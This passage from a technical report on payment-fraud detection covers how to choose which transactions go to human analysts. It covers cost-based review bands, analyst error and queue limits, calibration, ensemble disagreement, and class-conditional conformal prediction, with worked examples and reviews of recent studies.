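3. It gives every rule the same number of flags, set by what analysts can check. With a million test payments and a 1% budget, each rule flags exactly 10,000. Repeating the test at 0.5% and 2% shows whether the result depends on the budget.

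4. It compares at least four rules: random flags, the calibrated score alone, disagreement alone, and the two together. For the score alone, it flags the decisions with the lowest probability of being right and, as a separate rule, the payments closest to the cut-off. To combine score and disagreement, it can fit a logistic regression on the calibration months. A learned error predictor and a novelty detector are worthwhile additions. Predictive entropy is useful only as a check on the software, because it must pick the same payments as closeness to 0.5.

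5. It repeats the score-only rule with one calibrated network as the predictor. This shows how much the ensemble gains by making better decisions, which the comparison of flags on frozen decisions leaves out.

6. It counts the missed frauds and the false alarms that each rule catches, separately and with their amounts in euros.

7. It checks whether the difference could be chance by looking at errors that only one of two rules caught. Suppose disagreement alone finds 50 missed frauds that the score does not, and the score finds 30 that disagreement does not. If the rules were equally good, the 80 would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so 50 is more than two standard deviations from the expected 40. Frauds often come in bursts, so the team should also resample whole days and see whether the advantage survives.

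8. It compares payments with nearly the same score. Among 10,000 payments with calibrated scores between 4% and 6%, about 500 should be fraudulent. If the 1,000 payments with the most disagreement contain 120 frauds, their rate is 12%, against 4.2% for the other 9,000, and disagreement has added information that the score lacked. If both rates are near 5%, it has added nothing at that level of risk.

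Public data are usually too small for the seventh step. The last third of the ULB data would contain roughly 160 frauds if they were spread evenly over time, and a model with 80% recall would miss about 32 of them. If one rule caught seven of these that the other missed, and the other caught three that the first missed, the result would be only 1.3 standard deviations from an even split. A large issuer can collect enough missed frauds in a few months. If disagreement still catches no more of them than the calibrated score does, the bank can drop disagreement from the flagging rule and keep the ensemble only if its average score leads to better decisions.

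## Setting the review rule from costs and analyst capacity

Comparing flagging rules at the same number of flags shows which rule is best, but not how many payments are worth reviewing, which depends on what each decision costs. A missed fraud usually costs the bank far more than an analyst's time, and the cost of blocking a genuine customer is somewhere in between. Once the bank has estimated all three costs, it can calculate the review band, the range of fraud scores for which a review is cheaper than approving or blocking automatically.

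### The cheapest of three actions

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a classifier that may decline to decide. If all errors cost the same, the classifier should decline whenever its probability of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. For example, if any wrong decision costs $20 and a review costs $4, the bank should review transactions with a fraud probability between 20% and 80%, because either decision would have more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

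In fraud detection the two errors have different costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, handles this by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means refusing a payment that is probably legitimate. Let *p* be the calibrated fraud probability, *L* the loss from approving a fraud and *F* the cost of blocking a legitimate payment. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are

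approve: *pL*

block: (1 − *p*)*F*

Approving and blocking a payment have equal expected costs when the probability of fraud is *p* = *F*/(*L* + *F*), where *L* is the loss from approving a fraudulent payment and *F* is the cost of blocking a legitimate one. With *L* = $200 and *F* = $20, this threshold is 9.1%. A bank without analysts should block every payment above the threshold, although ten out of eleven payments at the threshold are legitimate.

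A review costs *R*, assuming for now that the analyst always finds the right answer. It is the cheapest action when

*R*/*L* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*

With *R* = $4, the review band runs from 2% to 80%. The last column of the table shows how much a review saves compared with the cheaper automatic action.

| Fraud probability | Approve | Block | Review | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.00 | $19.80 | $4 | −$2.00 |
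| 5% | $10.00 | $19.00 | $4 | $6.00 |
| 9.1% | $18.18 | $18.18 | $4 | $14.18 |
| 50% | $100.00 | $10.00 | $4 | $6.00 |
| 90% | $180.00 | $2.00 | $4 | −$2.00 |

A review saves the most money when the fraud probability is near 9%, where approving and blocking cost the same. At 50% it saves no more than at 5%, because the bank can block the payment at an expected cost of $10. Predictive entropy peaks at 50%, so a bank that ranked these payments by entropy would send analysts those near 50% before those near 9%, where a review saves more.

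The €180 headphone payment, which has a 45% risk of fraud, also falls inside the band if the bank's costs are the same in euros. Blocking it is the cheaper automatic action and would cost €11 on average, so a €4 phone call would save an average of €7.

The rule depends on accurate cost figures, and Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. One well-known set of loan costs counts forgone profit when the bank refuses a good borrower, but lost principal when it lends to a bad one. For fraud, *L* should be the bank's loss after any recovery. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where the official recovery process returned only 9% of the accepted disputed value in 2025. A card issuer that can charge a fraud back to the merchant may lose much less than the payment amount. *L* should also include any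 later fraud on the same card that a block would have prevented.

### Why the band depends on the amount

For a payment with a possible loss of $20, the same formula gives a review band from 20% to 80% fraud probability, and a review saves the most at 50%. At a fraud probability of 5%, reviewing a $200 payment saves $6, but reviewing a $20 payment loses $3.

No single band works for both payment sizes. If the bank used the 2% to 80% band for $20 payments, it would spend $4 each to review some payments with an expected loss of 40 cents. If it used the 20% to 80% band for $200 payments, it would approve some without review that have an expected loss of $38.

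If the loss is below $5, the band disappears and no fraud probability justifies a $4 review. A review can pay for itself only if it costs less than *LF*/(*L* + *F*), which is $18.18 for the $200 payment. Singh and colleagues calculate a similar break-even cost for reviews triggered by conformal prediction. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which the median payment by the AI agents studied was $0.007 and one human review cost 143 times as much. Reviewing accounts makes more sense than reviewing payments this small. A $1 purchase that a thief makes to test a stolen card can still justify a review, because the loss at stake includes the purchases that would follow.

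Blocking a payment never costs more than *F*, the cost of a wrong block, so if *F* is fixed at $20, a review can't save more than $16, even on a payment of $50,000. A fixed cost is unrealistic if blocking a house deposit does more harm than blocking a payment for headphones. In Elkan's card example, the cost of a wrong refusal grows with the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 plus a forgone fee of 2%, and refusing a fraud brings a benefit of $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment above a fraud probability of 34%, a $200 payment above 9.8% and a $5,000 payment above 2.3%. Zeimarani and colleagues use a similar form, charging 50 reais plus 2% of the amount for each wrong block.

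Using recorded data, Deng compares fraud's share of the money a system approved automatically with its share of the number of payments approved. The share of money was 3.17 times the share of payments on the ULB card data, 1.21 times on IEEE-CIS and 0.043 times on Elliptic++. If a review rule limited the share of approved payments that are fraudulent, that share would therefore understate the share of money lost by a factor of about three on ULB and overstate it by a factor of about 23 on Elliptic++.

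### Analysts who make mistakes

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include the reviewer's errors in the cost of a review. If an analyst gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not the payment is fraudulent, the expected cost becomes

review: *R* + *e*[*pL* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

The band then shrinks from both ends:

| Analyst error rate | Band for a $200 loss | Band for a $20 loss |
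|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% to 80% | 20% to 80% |
| 5% | 2.6% to 52% | 25% to 75% |
| 10% | 3.3% to 37% | 30% to 70% |
| 20% | 4.9% to 21% | 40% to 60% |
| 30% | 6.8% to 14% | none |

For the $200 payment, most of the change is at high fraud probabilities. An analyst who wrongly clears a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200, while a wrong automatic block costs only $20, so blocking without a review soon becomes the safer choice as the probability of fraud rises.

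Analysts may also find some frauds much harder to recognise than others. Zeimarani and colleagues assume analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams in which a fraudster persuades the customer to pay. They also assume analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. With these rates and a $200 loss, the band is 2.7% to 31% for suspected takeovers and 4.2% to 14% for suspected scams. The rates are guesses, so a bank would need to measure its own.

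Yu and colleagues tested their rule on river temperatures instead of fraud. Missing a day when the water was dangerously warm for salmon cost 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. With perfect simulated reviewers, the rule cost 0.567 a day. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, it cost 1.563, even though it accounted for the reviewers' accuracy. Using no reviewers and adjusting the model's cut-off to the costs gave a daily cost of 0.596. The rule did badly with poor reviewers partly because it compared a review only with the model's original decision at a cut-off of 0.5, not with the cheaper of the two automatic actions. A bank that makes the same comparison will overestimate what its analysts contribute.

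### Spending a limited number of reviews

Most banks can't review every payment in the band. Yu and colleagues prove that a team with time for *k* reviews should take the *k* cases with the largest expected savings, stopping early if no remaining review is expected to save money. This works because each review changes the total cost by its own saving, whichever other cases the team reviews. Additional reviews bring smaller and smaller savings because the team takes the largest first.

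For example, suppose analysts have time for two of these five payments, with *F* = $20, *R* = $4 and no analyst errors:

| Payment | Fraud probability | Loss | Cheapest automatic action | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $200 | approve, $18 | $14 |
| B | 3% | $500 | approve, $15 | $11 |
| C | 50% | $200 | block, $10 | $6 |
| D | 50% | $20 | either, $10 | $6 |
| E | 1% | $200 | approve, $2 | −$2 |

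Reviewing A and B saves $25. Ranking by entropy would select C and D, and reviewing those saves $12. If some reviews take longer than others, the bank should rank payments by saving per minute of review time.

When the queue is full, each review effectively costs more. If the last review of the day saves $10, another payment is worth reviewing in its place only if doing so saves more than that, as though each review cost $14. The review band then narrows to between 7% and 30% for a $200 loss and disappears for a $20 loss.

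The bank doesn't know in the morning which payments will arrive in the afternoon, but it can use past days to set a minimum saving and raise it when the queue grows. The average workload is a poor guide to how often the queue will grow. In Deng's simulation on the ULB data, analysts had to review 35% of payments in the median hour, but all of them in at least one hour in twenty.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) let the review threshold depend on the queue. Their system sends a social media post to a moderator if the expected harm from deciding automatically exceeds the estimated delay the review would cause, and this estimate grows with the number of similar posts already waiting. For a payment with a known amount, their measure of harm reduces to the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*F*, the same quantity as in the savings calculation.

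Zeimarani and colleagues compared two review policies on simulated fraud. A Pix transfer is final within seconds, but a bank may hold a suspicious one for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through. One policy used fixed thresholds to pass, review or block transfers. The other raised its review threshold as the queue lengthened and never blocked transfers automatically.

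| | Fixed thresholds with blocking | Queue-aware threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost, six analysts | 12% | 22% |
| Value lost, three analysts | 32% | 31% |
| Alerts that expired, three analysts | 77% | 12% |

With no intervention, victims lost 78% of the value. Halving the team removed the fixed policy's advantage because most of its alerts expired before anyone saw them. An early run with four analysts favoured the queue-aware policy by 4.6 percentage points, but ten new runs did not confirm that it was better. Scheduling analysts at the busiest times instead of evenly through the day cut the share of the fixed policy's alerts that expired from 52% to 2% without adding hours. The simulated fraud model was probably better than a real one, so the differences between policies are more informative than the absolute losses.

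If an alert expires before an analyst reviews it, the payment is approved, so queuing a risky payment can cost more than blocking it. Suppose a $200 payment has a 30% fraud probability and its alert has a 77% chance of expiring. The expected cost is about $47 if the bank queues the payment and $14 if it blocks it. When the queue is too long, the bank should block such payments and save reviews for cases that analysts can reach in time.

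### How an overstated probability misdirects reviews

Ranking payments by savings requires accurate probabilities as well as correctly ordered scores. Suppose engineers kept only one in 100 legitimate payments for training and never corrected the scores for this. A $200 payment with a true fraud probability of 0.1% gets a score of 0.09, so the bank expects a review to save $14. Approving the payment would cost only 20 cents on average, so the review wastes $3.80. A payment with a true probability of 9% gets a score of 0.91, and the bank blocks it without a review. The scores are still in the correct order, so a ranking measure such as AUROC would not reveal the mistake.

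Errors in the fraud probabilities for just one group of payments also waste reviews. Suppose the team can check 500 payments, each review costs $4, and each payment has a possible loss of $200. The model gives 500 payments to new shops a fraud probability of 8%, although the true figure is 2%, and correctly gives 500 payments to familiar shops 6%. The bank reviews the payments to new shops, expecting to save $12 on each after the cost of the review, but saves nothing. Reviewing the payments to familiar shops would have saved $8 each, or $4,000 in total.

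*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A bank could similarly choose the pair of lower and upper thresholds that would have cost least on past payments. But it would have to do this for each range of amounts, with few frauds in each, so recalibrating the score is usually more practical. In the river study, a deliberately overconfident model cost 1.478 a day when the rule used its raw confidence, and 0.566 when the rule used a risk of error estimated from held-out data.

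### Whether disagreement should change the decision

The rule uses only one probability per payment, and a bank that wants the lowest expected cost on a single payment can ignore disagreement between networks. Expected costs rise or fall in a straight line with *p*, so averaging the costs under each network gives the same result as using the average score. In the entropy example, three networks scored one payment 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8 and all scored another 0.3. If both payments are for $200 and the networks are equally plausible, the expected cost is $60 for approving either payment and $14 for blocking it. A review by a perfect analyst saves $10 on either one.

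Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that, in general, once people specify what their errors cost, those costs determine which uncertainty measure to use. Aversion to large losses doesn't change this for one payment. A bank that considers losing $1 million once worse than losing $200 five thousand times can express that by raising *L*. The payment still has only two possible outcomes, and the average score determines the chance of each.

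*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes abstaining only when epistemic uncertainty is high. It measures this uncertainty by regret, the extra expected cost of deciding without knowing which model is right. For the payment on which the networks disagree, blocking has an expected cost of $14. If the bank knew which network was right, it would approve the payment at a fraud probability of 0.05, with an expected cost of $10, and block it at 0.8, with an expected cost of $4. The average across the three networks is $8, so the regret is $6. When all three networks return 0.3, the regret is zero. A rule that required a regret of at least $4 would therefore review only the disputed payment, and the bank would lose the $10 it could save by reviewing the other one.

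Whether that is a mistake depends on what the analyst can find out. A call to the cardholder can reveal whether either payment is fraudulent. An analyst who only rereads the same records can at best learn the true fraud probability. In that case, reviewing the disputed payment costs $4 plus the remaining expected loss of $8, which is $2 less than blocking it. Reviewing the other costs $4 plus $14, which is $4 more than blocking it. The right measure is therefore regret when a review can only correct the model's estimate, and total expected cost when it can reveal the outcome.

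*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) proves that both rules belong to one family. The best score for minimising expected loss weights aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty equally, and the best score for minimising regret uses only the epistemic part. When both loss and regret are limited, the best score lies between these two. The paper also compares fourteen methods, mainly on images labelled by several people. Some ranked near the top for one purpose and near the bottom for another, so a method that is good at spotting unfamiliar inputs may be a poor guide to which payments to review.

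Disagreement between networks is a stronger reason to review a payment when the bank can also use the result to decide how to handle future payments. Suppose 1,000 similar $200 payments will arrive next month, and three networks estimate their fraud probability at 0.1%, 0.1% and 4%. At the average of 1.4%, approving a payment has an expected cost of $2.80, so a $4 review loses $1.20. But if 4% is correct, the bank should review all the payments and would save an average of $4 on each. Knowing which estimate is correct before the payments arrive would therefore be worth about $1,300 on average. Reviewing 100 payments as a trial has an expected net cost of $120. The trial would have a 98% chance of finding at least one fraud if the rate is 4%, compared with 10% if it is 0.1%. If all three networks had correctly estimated 1.4%, the trial would have the same expected net cost, but the bank would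 learn nothing useful from it.

Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions. They allow only one such post at a time so that learning doesn't use up the moderators' capacity. *JUCAL* also recommends epistemic uncertainty for choosing which labels to collect and total uncertainty for predicting an outcome. Choosing which payments a bank should review to gather labels is a separate problem, because the bank also has to learn about payments that no model scores as suspicious.

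Disagreement between the networks also matters because it can mean that losses are correlated. Approving the same 1,000 payments has an expected loss of $2,800 whether or not the networks disagree. If every network correctly returns 1.4%, the total loss has a standard deviation of about $740. If the networks disagree, the total will probably be around either $200 or $8,000, and the standard deviation is about $3,750. A bank that cares only about its average loss can ignore this difference, but one with a monthly loss limit has reason to review some of the disputed payments, even at a small expected cost, because approving them all could lead to a loss far above the average.

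The hardest case is when the bank doubts the networks' average score, since networks trained on the same records can share an error. If payments on which the networks disagree are fraudulent more often than their average scores imply, the bank can use the disagreement to correct the fraud probability and apply the same cost rule, without a separate flag.

Results from Yu and colleagues favour this approach. They estimated the risk of error from six kinds of signal, including ensemble disagreement, entropy and distance from the training data. This estimate ranked errors slightly better than the model's confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but led to a higher daily cost, 0.567 against 0.416. They also compared the six-signal estimate with confidence recalibrated on the same data, across twelve other models. Using the six signals led to lower costs for seven models but slightly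 higher costs on average, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The study covered one fairly easy task with simulated reviewers, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra signals in fraud detection.

Recalibration can't help where the bank has no relevant outcomes. Yu and colleagues added a rule that treated any day far from the training data as having at least a 50% chance of error. At ten other river sites, the rule sent every day to review. That was the lowest-cost policy at eight of them, but only with perfect reviewers who had unlimited time. When reviewers could check exactly half the days and were right 95% of the time, the rule cost 1.773 a day, almost the same as the 1.778 from using confidence alone. The rule detected that the sites were unfamiliar but did not identify which days most needed review.

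Very large payments raise the same difficulty even when they look familiar. If a fraudulent payment could lose $100,000 and a review costs $4, the review band starts at a fraud probability of 0.004%.

By Deng's formula, the bank would need about 75,000 checked payments of that kind, even if none turned out to be fraudulent, to be 95% confident that the true probability was lower. Few banks have that many comparable large payments, so neither the average score nor the networks' agreement can show that such a payment is safe to approve without review. A fixed rule that sends every payment above a certain amount to an analyst is easier to defend.

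## Flagging with an error guarantee through conformal prediction

The cost rule needs accurate fraud probabilities, but conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate even when the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The bank chooses an error rate it can tolerate, such as missing 10% of frauds, and uses past cases to find score thresholds that keep errors within that rate on average. The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, as if past and future payments had been shuffled together.

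### From past cases to a set of labels

The usual version, split conformal prediction, holds some labelled cases back from training and uses them to set a threshold. This step is called calibration, but it does not correct probabilities.

1. The engineer trains the model and freezes it.
2. For each calibration case, she computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits. The common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. A fraud that the model scored 0.9 gets 0.1, and a legitimate payment with the same score gets 0.9.
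3. She chooses an error rate α, sorts the *n* nonconformity scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This value is the threshold *q*.
4. For a new payment, she tries both labels and keeps each one whose nonconformity score is no higher than *q*. The labels she keeps form the prediction set.

With 19 calibration payments and α = 10%, *k* is 18. If the 18th score is 0.30, a label needs a probability of at least 0.70 to enter the set. A payment with a fraud score of 0.05 gets the set {legitimate}.

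If the new payment is exchangeable with the other 19, the nonconformity score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The set contains the true label whenever that score is among the lowest 18, so the probability that it does is guaranteed to be at least 18 in 20. The share of cases whose set contains the true label is called coverage. On a risk-coverage curve, coverage instead means the share of cases decided automatically.

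The guarantee holds even when the model is poor, but the prediction sets get larger. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) checked passport photographs against 14 rules. The share of sets containing both labels rose from 4% with all the available features to 55% with only weak ones, while coverage of rule violations stayed above its 90% target.

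### One label to decide, two or none to review

Singh and colleagues assign an action to each set. The set {legitimate} means approve, and {fraud} means block. If a set contains both labels or neither, the case goes to an analyst.

The headphone payment, with its score of 0.45, can produce either an empty set or a set with both labels, depending on *q*. If *q* is 0.30, neither label reaches the required probability of 0.70, so the set is empty. If *q* is 0.60, each label needs only 0.40, so the set contains both. Either way, the analyst receives the payment because its score is near the middle. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova point out that, with two labels and one threshold, the method is Chow's rule with a particular cut-off for confidence. It flags scores in a band around 0.5, as predictive entropy does.

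With this nonconformity score, the set depends only on the fraud score, so an empty set can't be a sign of an unusual case, although Singh and colleagues interpret it as one. If the model scores a payment by a brand-new method at 0.02, the payment gets the same set as a weekly grocery order with that score.

### Why rare fraud escapes the ordinary guarantee

The guarantee so far holds only on average over all payments, nearly all of which are legitimate. If 1% are fraudulent, a system that labels every payment legitimate has 99% coverage. A system could therefore meet a 90% target while missing every fraud and getting another 9% of payments wrong.

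The algorithm can easily produce this outcome. With 10,000 calibration payments, 100 of them fraudulent, *k* is 9,001. If the 9,001 lowest nonconformity scores all belong to legitimate payments, *q* might be 0.03. The prediction set then includes "fraud" only if its probability is at least 0.97, which perhaps no fraud reaches. Frauds with fraud probabilities between 0.03 and 0.97 get an empty set and at least reach an analyst, but the bank approves those below 0.03, even though coverage is still 90%.

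Overall coverage is therefore a poor measure of coverage on fraud cases. *Integrating Model Explainability and Uncertainty Quantification for Trustworthy Fraud Detection* reports coverage close to 90% for two tree models on PaySim, a simulated set of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions. Frauds are so rare in PaySim that the models could reach this coverage without covering any of them.

Singh and colleagues measured the problem in 3,150 runs across 15 public tabular datasets, seven kinds of model, three calibration settings and ten random seeds. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 30.5% of minority cases on average. On records of truck failures, where 1.7% of cases were positive, boosted trees covered 0.8% of the positive cases. On Taiwanese credit card defaults, where 22% were positive, coverage was 58%.

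### A separate threshold for each class

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates one threshold from the calibration frauds and another from the legitimate calibration payments, so the guarantee holds for each class separately. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, this raised average coverage of the minority class by 61.7 percentage points, to 92.2%. On the truck data, minority-class coverage rose to 89.8%.

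This gives two cut-offs on the fraud score. The prediction set includes "fraud" when the score is above a level that about 90% of calibration frauds exceed, and "legitimate" when the score is below a level that about 90% of legitimate calibration payments stay under. Only the order of the scores matters, so a bank that undersampled legitimate payments in training doesn't have to correct the scores first.

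The bank can choose a different error rate for each class, and with rare fraud it should. Suppose that, among the million payments with 2,000 frauds, the scores are spread like this:

| Score above | Share of frauds | Share of legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 0.1% |

With a 10% error limit for both classes, the prediction set includes "legitimate" for scores below 0.001 and "fraud" for scores above 0.01. Payments that score between 0.001 and 0.01 get an empty set. With a 10% limit for frauds and a 0.1% limit for legitimate payments, the set includes "legitimate" for scores below 0.40, so payments that score between 0.01 and 0.40 get both labels.

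| Limits (fraud, legitimate) | Approved | Reviewed | Blocked | Frauds approved | Legitimate payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 898,280 | 69,980 | 31,740 | 80 | 29,940 |
| 10%, 0.1% | 968,260 | 29,542 | 2,198 | 200 | 998 |

Both rules meet their error guarantees, but the first blocks almost 30,000 genuine customers. Even a 10% limit allows many errors when it applies to 998,000 people.

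### How many frauds the thresholds need

If the position *k* exceeds the number of calibration frauds *n*, the threshold is infinite, so every prediction set includes "fraud" and the bank can't approve anything automatically. Avoiding this requires (*n* + 1)(1 − α) ≤ *n*, which means the bank needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration frauds.

| Limit on uncovered frauds | Minimum calibration frauds | Payments needed at 0.2% fraud |
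|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4,500 |
| 5% | 19 | 9,500 |
| 1% | 99 | 49,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 499,500 |

These minimums make the guarantee valid, but one particular bank's miss rate can still be well above 10%, because the 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. With nine frauds, the threshold is the score of the fraud that looked most legitimate. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine come from the 80% of frauds that are easiest to detect, in which case more than 20% of future frauds will score below the threshold and be missed. With 100 calibration frauds, the true miss rate will typically be between 7% and 13%, and with 400 it will typically be between 8.5% and 11.5%. One of the photograph rules had about 12 calibration violations, and its measured coverage varied from 60% to 100% over ten random splits, partly because the test sets were small too.

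The ULB card data contain barely enough frauds to support a 1% limit. Berlin set aside 59,809 of those payments for calibration, including 103 frauds. At 1%, *k* is 103, so the lowest-scoring fraud alone would set the threshold, and one mislabelled payment could change it substantially. Singh and colleagues recommend smoothing the scores or pooling similar groups when there are fewer than 50 minority cases.

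A bank might also want the guarantee to hold for each fraud scheme separately, since a 10% overall miss rate could mean that the system misses every case of four schemes out of forty. If 2,000 frauds span forty schemes and a fifth of those frauds go to calibration, each scheme has ten calibration cases on average, one more than the minimum for a 10% limit.

### When the reviews pay for themselves

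Singh and colleagues set the cost of a missed positive at 10 and of a false alarm at 1, the same ratio as the $200 and $20 in the running example. Their average costs seem to exclude reviews, because one rule refers 72% of cases for review at a total cost of only 0.021 per case. The last column below adds a fee of 0.5 for each review.

| Rule | Minority coverage | Sent to review | Cost without fees | Cost with fees |
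|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary conformal | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.48 |
| Class-conditional | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.33 |
| Class-conditional with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.38 |

On these figures, a review fee of 0.5 eliminates the advantage over a plain cut-off. But elsewhere Singh and colleagues report a cost of 0.313 at that fee, against 0.510 for the cut-off, a saving of 39%. The two sets of averages can't both be right for the same runs, so the size of the saving is uncertain. Lowering the fee to 0.2, the equivalent of $4, would reduce the cost of the class-conditional rule to 0.22.

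They also derive the review cost at which the conformal rule and the cut-off break even:

break-even cost = (savings from fewer false alarms + savings from fewer missed frauds) / share of cases reviewed

Each saving is the fall in the error rate, multiplied by the share of cases in that class and the cost of one error. Suppose a single cut-off at 9.1%, the best one without analysts, misses 25% of the frauds in the example and blocks 0.2% of legitimate payments. Compared with this cut-off, the second conformal rule approves 300 fewer frauds, saving $60,000, and blocks 998 fewer customers, saving $19,960. Dividing the total by 29,542 reviews gives a saving of $2.71 per review, so a $4 review loses money on average, even with perfect analysts. The first rule blocks so many more customers than the cut-off that its total saving is negative, and it would do worse than the cut-off even if reviews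 were free.

The second rule loses money because the 10% limit ignores costs. It forces the bank to review payments with a fraud probability as low as 1%, but a $4 review of a $200 payment is worthwhile only when that probability is above 2%. Singh and colleagues compared their rule with cut-offs and other ways of abstaining, but not with a review band calculated from the costs, which would have been the strongest baseline.

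Their averages are also only a rough guide to card fraud. They report no separate costs or review rate for the ULB data, and the median share of positive cases across the 15 tables is 6.6%. Of the datasets they discuss, the truck data is closest to card fraud in how rare positive cases are. On that data, the rule cut costs by 65% but referred 34% of cases, a larger share than any card issuer could review.

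### Three applications from 2026

Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, applied the class-conditional method to a simulated ledger of about 5 million transfers, 0.1% of them illicit, between half a million accounts. Their models are graph networks, which combine information about a transfer with information about the accounts and transfers around it. They trained the models on the earliest transfers, calibrated them on the next 658,773, of which 651 were illicit, and tested them on the last 1.24 million.

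At a 1% error limit, the simplest model gave both labels to 30% of transfers, a larger version of it to 23%, and the best model, which also passes information backwards along each transfer, to 12%. All three had the same nominal guarantee, so the advantage of the better model is that fewer transfers need review. Even 12% is roughly 148,000 transfers in about ten days.

The best model's sets also show what happens as the limit tightens:

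| Error limit | Only "illicit" | Only "normal" | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 82.7% | 0% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 85.4% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 8.7% | 86.6% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 85.4% | 12.0% | 0% |

At the 20% limit the two cut-offs leave a gap, at 10% they almost meet, and below that they overlap. Shahbazi and colleagues treat the 10% row as the main result and an average set size of 1 as ideal. But at that limit the model labels about 180,000 transfers illicit when only 2,094 are, so at least 98.8% of these confident labels are wrong. Small sets are therefore a misleading goal when one class is this rare. The percentages are approximate because the reported coverage of the two classes doesn't always match the overall figure. At the 1% limit, the best model left out 2.3% of illicit transfers, which is more than chance would normally explain. A plausible cause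 is a change between the calibration and test periods.

*Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) changes the nonconformity score to try to shrink the prediction sets. A fraudulent payment often sits among legitimate ones, which makes its surroundings look safe. The paper's method, ProtoCP, learns a few typical patterns ("prototypes") for each class and uses them to decide which earlier neighbouring payments are relevant. It then adds a measure of the payment's difference from those neighbours to the usual score, averages the result with the neighbours' own scores, and sets a separate threshold for each class.

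They report average set sizes and count an empty set as two labels, so the size minus one is the share a bank would review. On S-FFSD, a simulated payments dataset with a 95% target, the results were:

| Method | Frauds covered | Frauds reviewed | Legitimate payments reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual score, one threshold | 90% | 75% | 21% |
| Usual score, threshold per class | 95% | 95% | 34% |
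| Best rival graph method, threshold per class | 95% | 53% | 13% |
| ProtoCP | 96% | 26% | 9% |

The method in the second row meets its target by sending nearly every fraud to an analyst, along with a third of the genuine payments. ProtoCP reaches the same coverage with far fewer reviews. This is good evidence that a payment's surroundings add information to the model's score. The gain was smaller on the money-laundering ledger that Shahbazi and colleagues used. There, ProtoCP and the best rival with a single threshold would each send 7% of legitimate transfers to review, compared with 13% for the usual score.

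However, this coverage is an observed result, not a guarantee, because Chen and colleagues trained the prototypes and the extra term on the same calibration cases that set the thresholds. The counting argument requires the scoring rule to be fixed before those cases are used. Otherwise, the rule will fit them better than it fits new payments. Chen and colleagues also state that the method offers no new guarantee when fraud changes over time.

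DISCO, a card-fraud system published in *Decision Support Systems* in 2026, controls only one of the two errors. As Deng describes it, DISCO trains a network to place similar payments close together, then uses a conformal threshold to limit the share of frauds it misses, and recalibrates on a rolling window of cases. For a bank using such a limit at 5% with 500 calibration frauds, *k* is 476, so the bank may approve only payments that score below the 25th-lowest fraud score, a level that 24 of the 500 frauds fell under. The bank could still set the upper cut-off based on costs, which avoids the many wrong blocks that a shared 10% limit produces.

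### What the bound leaves open

A 10% limit on missed frauds means that, of all frauds, the system wrongly approves at most 10% on average. It is tempting to read it as a 10% chance that an approved payment is fraudulent, but that is a different quantity, which Deng calls the action-conditional risk. If *π* is the base rate, *m* the share of frauds approved and *a* the share of legitimate payments approved, then

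chance that an approved payment is fraud = *πm* / [*πm* + (1 − *π*)*a*]

In the second conformal rule above, *m* is 10% and *a* is 97%, so the chance is 0.02%, or about one in 4,800. If the base rate were 20%, as it might be among insurance claims already under suspicion, the same *m* and *a* would give 2.5%. The conformal limit would hold in both cases. The difference is more troubling for blocked payments, 45% of which are legitimate even though the rule blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments.

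A related method does limit the share of alerts that are false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) applied it to card fraud with an isolation forest. Each new payment gets a p-value, roughly the share of legitimate calibration payments that look at least as unusual. The bank sorts the p-values of a batch of *m* payments and flags the *j* lowest, where *j* is the largest number for which the *j*th p-value is no higher than α*j*/*m*. On average, at most a share α of the flagged payments are legitimate. The method needs no labelled frauds for calibration, but it does not guarantee how many frauds it will catch.

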